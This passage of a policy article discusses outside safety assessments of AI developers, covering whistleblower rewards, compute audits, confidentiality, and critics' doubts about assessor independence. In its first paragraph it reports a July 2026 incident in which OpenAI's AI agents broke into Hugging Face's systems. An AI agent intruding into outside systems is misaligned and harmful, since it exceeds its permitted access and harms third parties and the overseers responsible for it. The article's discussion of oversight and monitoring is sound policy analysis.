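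More recently, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the company. METR took part in that investigation, which followed a July 2026 incident where OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the researchers had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, thezvi argues, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

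Rewards could offset some of this risk, but neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If companies put compute disclosures in their financial reports, as Dean and Larsen suggest, an employee who exposed a false disclosure might qualify.

### The developers' objections

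Developers worry most about protecting their secrets. NDTV, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. But the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

For compute, an auditor can avoid much of this by publishing only a conclusion, for example that the recorded total matches the logs to within 30%. The auditor would still have to see the figures, so Anthropic separates METR's embedded team from the rest of METR. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

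Each additional person with access gives spies and hackers another possible way in. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes restrictions on which programs its computers can run, extra encryption for certain sensitive material and automatic alerts about suspicious logins. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Outsiders can also make a company safer. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

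Some companies also fear that oversight will slow them down. John Strand, who owns a security company, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that AI models going rogue are also a business risk. Checking one compute figure should be cheap. Four auditors working for six weeks at an assumed €10,000 a week each would cost €240,000, or 0.8% of the cost of a €30 million training run. The check could take more staff time if researchers had to explain hundreds of experiments.

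### The critics' objections

Critics point out that developers choose who evaluates them. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but they still value access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce sees. An assessor in this position has some reason to keep the relationship friendly. Transluce has promised to publish the requests OpenAI refuses, which helps by showing readers where its access was limited.

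Goodfire has a closer commercial connection to OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks more like contract work. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial, would weaken both kinds of dependence, but no developer has agreed to either.

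The scope of the work has drawn more criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine.

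OpenAI replied to Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. These points are a fair defence of a pilot, but they don't explain why the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

More access would also require more people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had too few people. Three people spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, Mother Jones reports.

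Checking a compute figure is a much smaller task than assessing the safety of a whole company. Six people could compare a developer's log with its cloud bills, sample 300 jobs at random and question the staff responsible for the largest exclusions. They would need permission to see the log, the bills and the figure the developer recorded for the EU.
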